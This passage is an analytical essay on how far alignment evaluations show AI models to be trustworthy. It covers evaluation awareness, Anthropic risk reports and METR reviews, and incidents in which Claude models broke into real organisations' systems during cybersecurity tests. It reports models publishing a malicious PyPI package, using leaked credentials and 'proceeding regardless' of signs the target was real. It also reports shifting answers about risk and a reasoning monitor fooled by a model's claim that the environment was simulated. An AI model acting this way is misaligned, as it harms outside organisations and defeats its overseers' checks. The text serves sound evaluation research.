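The problem is worse if a model can recognise when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the earlier example, a trustee's aims conflict with the trustor's in 1 situation out of 1,000, so an examiner needs about 3,000 random situations for a 95% chance of including a conflict. If the trustee recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, only 300 are informative, and the chance that none of the 300 contains a conflict is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the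 company believes.

Ordinary use gives a different kind of evidence, because a model is less likely to treat it as a test. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would have been less confident without several weeks of use in which nothing had gone wrong.

### Whether good conduct carries over

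Even if a model never recognised a test, an audit could cover only some situations, and its value would depend on how well the model's behaviour in those predicted its behaviour in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

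A model that has practised on similar cases can therefore get the same score as one that has learned something more general. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to know how the developer trained each model as well as how it performed. The child in Baier's example understood the purpose of his errand, so he brought the letter home when he found the postbox sealed. Training a model on reasons seems to make it behave more like this, whether or not that involves understanding.

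Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carry over much better than others. But together, the two accounts make it unsafe to assume that a model that behaves well in an audit will also behave well in situations unlike both its training and the audit.

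### Low risk without a judgement of goodwill

Anthropic's risk report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had previously rated this risk "very low". In support of its argument, the report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected.

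METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

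If the reviewers are right, people have grounds to rely on these models not to cause a catastrophe, but not to think the models are well disposed. Similarly, a bank can rely on a burglar not to rob it while he is in prison, without any evidence that he has reformed.

By Bayes' rule, if a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, its clean record barely changes the odds that its aims are good, because it would almost certainly have that record either way. Suppose a more capable model would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe by now if its aims were bad, and no chance if they were good. A clean record would then double the odds that its aims are good. This kind of evidence gets stronger only as models become more able to cause a catastrophe, which also makes it more dangerous to be wrong about their aims.

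A safety argument that relies on a model's weakness also holds only while the model stays weak, and it needs a good measure of the model's abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) based its agreement partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

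### A hard case: models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added a fourth case in September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

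Three of the models behaved quite differently from one another:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It had spent most of the session trying to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
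- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly reasoned that its target was a real company. It attacked anyway, on the assumption that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped.

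(The fourth model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.)

At first, these incidents looked like the result of false information. Anthropic wrote in July that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, the journalist Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still described an environment that had accidentally misled the model. On this view, the people who set up the tests were mainly at fault, and the models did nothing worse than trust their instructions.

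Anthropic has since withdrawn its July explanation and admits that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on its stated reasoning. In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. So it could interpret the evidence, but didn't use that ability during the incident.

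The mistaken set-up is also a poor explanation given a separate incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

The evidence of a failure of care is stronger. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one run its reasoning was "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Anthropic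 uses the word "reckless", which also describes a person who knows she may be harming someone and could check, but carries on without checking.

The model did change its behavior when a line of output explicitly identified the server as being on the public internet. It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders that only the systems named in its task were in scope also had an effect, but it faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the most recent text in its context, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

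It is much harder to establish whether goodwill failed too. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, so nothing points to ill will, but there are some signs of dishonesty. When Anthropic interrupted the run with questions, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. When asked at one point for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding in that case, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. These shifting answers can't all be honest reports of one belief, but the model may have had no settled belief to report.

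On Baier's account, a mere lack of goodwill also matters, and a person who behaved as Mythos 5 did would surely have shown a lack of it towards the companies she broke into. But if software can't have goodwill, the model also lacked it before the incident, so its absence doesn't explain what went wrong. The evidence shows at most that avoiding harm to outsiders was not a stable aim, since it controlled the model's behaviour when the harm was certain but not when it was merely likely.

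Mythos 5 showed the clearest lack of care. Opus 4.7 also showed too little, because it hardly ever questioned whether it had permission to attack a company it had identified as real. The internal research model tried to check but misjudged the evidence, which looks more like a failure of competence, although Anthropic thinks its judgement was biased towards continuing the task. Its decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most of the runs that Anthropic restarted from similar points.

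The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, but in this case Mythos 5 labelled the real world a test and behaved worse. Either way, a model's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour outside them. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. It is therefore hard to know whether the 30% rate is alarming or reflects a correct judgment that nobody could get hurt.

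### What the evaluations cover

The table compares four kinds of evaluation with the aspects of trust discussed so far. "Outside reviews" are assessments like METR's, in which people who don't work for the developer examine its evidence.

| Aspect of trust | Consistency tests | Honesty and sycophancy tests | Behavioural audits | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Measured | Partly measured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
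| Honesty | Unmeasured | Measured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| Care to avoid harming others | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| Goodwill | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Stability of aims outside tests | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| Users' trust calibration | Unmeasured | Partly measured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
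| Warranted distrust | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| Answerability | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured | Partly measured |
| Redress | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Trustworthiness of developers and evaluators | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Partly measured |

Several of the "partly measured" entries would be easy to mistake for gaps, because the relevant evidence comes from unusual places.

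**Users' trust calibration.** Cheng et al. recorded how much people trusted a sycophantic model, but not whether they trusted it in the right cases. Experiments by Kim et al. and Palod et al. did measure this, using answers the researchers had chosen. A developer could repeat such an experiment with each new model before release.

**Warranted distrust.** Developers use software monitors, a kind of institutional distrust, to flag suspicious behaviour by their models. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another new set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. People in the experiments on explanations similarly accepted wrong answers that came with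 fluent arguments. As with the test of doctors' distrust, a full test of monitors would also include harmless cases.

The break-ins also suggest testing whether a model can distrust its instructions. The instructions were false, and an appropriately distrustful model would have doubted them as the evidence mounted. Chu and Huang's scenarios test something close to this, but they give the model correct information about how reliable its partners are. Anthropic has now added a misconfigured exercise to its tests.

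Some evidence about whether models' aims stay stable outside tests comes from searching records of what models have already done. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no other case as severe, which is reassuring about one kind of misbehaviour. However, an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed an incident from January, and many of the 481 million came from training and evaluations rather than ordinary use.

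To be answerable, an agent has to give reasons that someone else can check. Lumbroso asks readers to imagine two coding agents that both report "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version", meaning that two sets of changes to a program clashed and the agent chose one. One agent says this because it is true, and the other says it to head off questions. If an agent adds that the older version relied on a component that no longer exists, a reviewer can look for the component. Lumbroso therefore proposes that agents state, for every important decision, what would have made them decide the other way. Evaluators could then score a record by whether a second reader can use it to predict what the agent will do when circumstances change.

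Anthropic's experiments on Mythos 5 in effect tested whether the model's stated reasons predicted its behaviour. While planning the upload, the model wrote in its reasoning that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable. A reader would have expected signs that the PyPI was real to stop it, but only an outright statement that it was real did so. The stated reason was therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour, and researchers discovered this only by changing the evidence and running the model again.

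We found almost no alignment evaluations that measure redress. Anthropic reports that it notified everyone affected by the break-ins, but notification is only a precondition for redress. An evaluator could measure the kind of redress that Alglave's passport applicant needs by filing complaints about known errors and recording how many the organisation corrects and how long it takes. This would test a company or public office rather than a model, so it would fall outside alignment evaluation.

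### Trusting the developers and the evaluators

Readers of an alignment evaluation also have to trust the people who produced it. After the break-ins, Anthropic published a detailed account of its models' misconduct and openly corrected its earlier explanation. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had also told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later had to retreat from that claim.

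When a critic, Nathan Calvin, raised the letter and other complaints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled it better. He also listed things the company had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting regulation and installing strict safeguards against biological weapons. This is the right kind of evidence, because a company that cared only about profit would be less likely to do such things. But it isn't conclusive, because, as Amodei pointed out, one could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

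Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts if they had enough access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

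These terms are an improvement. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Redactions still limit what readers can check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know they haven't seen everything. But they can't check whether the conclusions follow from the redacted evidence, and have to trust METR on this instead of Anthropic.

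In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR doesn't deserve that trust. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR also admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Some of these ties are close enough that an accountant would have to withdraw from an audit.

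METR's published conclusions are some evidence against the charge that it isn't independent. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have been unlikely to call the company's risk report far from adequate, or to suggest that its models had crossed a warning threshold. But the complaint about authority remains, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can penalise the bank, while METR can only publish. Embedded assessors can therefore provide evidence of whether a developer is trustworthy, but they can't hold it to account.

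### Assessing risk rather than trust

Evaluators could fairly object that they never claimed to measure trust. Anthropic makes claims about expected harm in its risk report, and METR assesses those claims in its reviews. Estimating the risk of catastrophe and calling it risk doesn't narrow the meaning of trustworthy AI. Both organizations name what they measure more carefully than the benchmark developers who report a "trustworthiness score".

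Readers go wrong when they treat a low risk rating as a general recommendation. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash needs to know whether the answer is likely to be right, whether the chatbot is only agreeing with her, and what she can do if the answer harms her. She could learn that the risk of catastrophe is low and still know none of this. The risk estimate also depends on trust, because METR's reviewers had to believe much of what Anthropic told them.

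Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, propose a broader standard for one kind of system in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues knowledge without continuous human input and shapes what people know. Such an agent might run experiments or write the news. They leave aside whether it really has beliefs, because they think its effects on people matter more. To deserve trust under their standard, an agent has to show that it is competent, make claims that are open to refutation, and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. Its aims should also fit people's own aims in seeking knowledge.

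The proposal covers several of the gaps in the table. If people can refute an agent's claims, the agent is answerable in roughly Lumbroso's sense. Marchal and colleagues also worry that people will lose skills they no longer practise, an effect on users that tests of models don't measure. They want technical records of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to think without AI. On their view, whether trust is well placed depends partly on the institutions around the agent.

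Marchal and colleagues offer a plan rather than a set of tests, and virtuous behaviour will be the hardest part to test. Soon after Mythos 5 reached the internet, its reasoning included the remark that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". The reasoning then turned to whether the site was real, included a statement that attacking the real site would be wrong, and ended with the fairly confident conclusion that the model was in a simulation. An evaluator who read only that passage might have rated the model highly for intellectual honesty.
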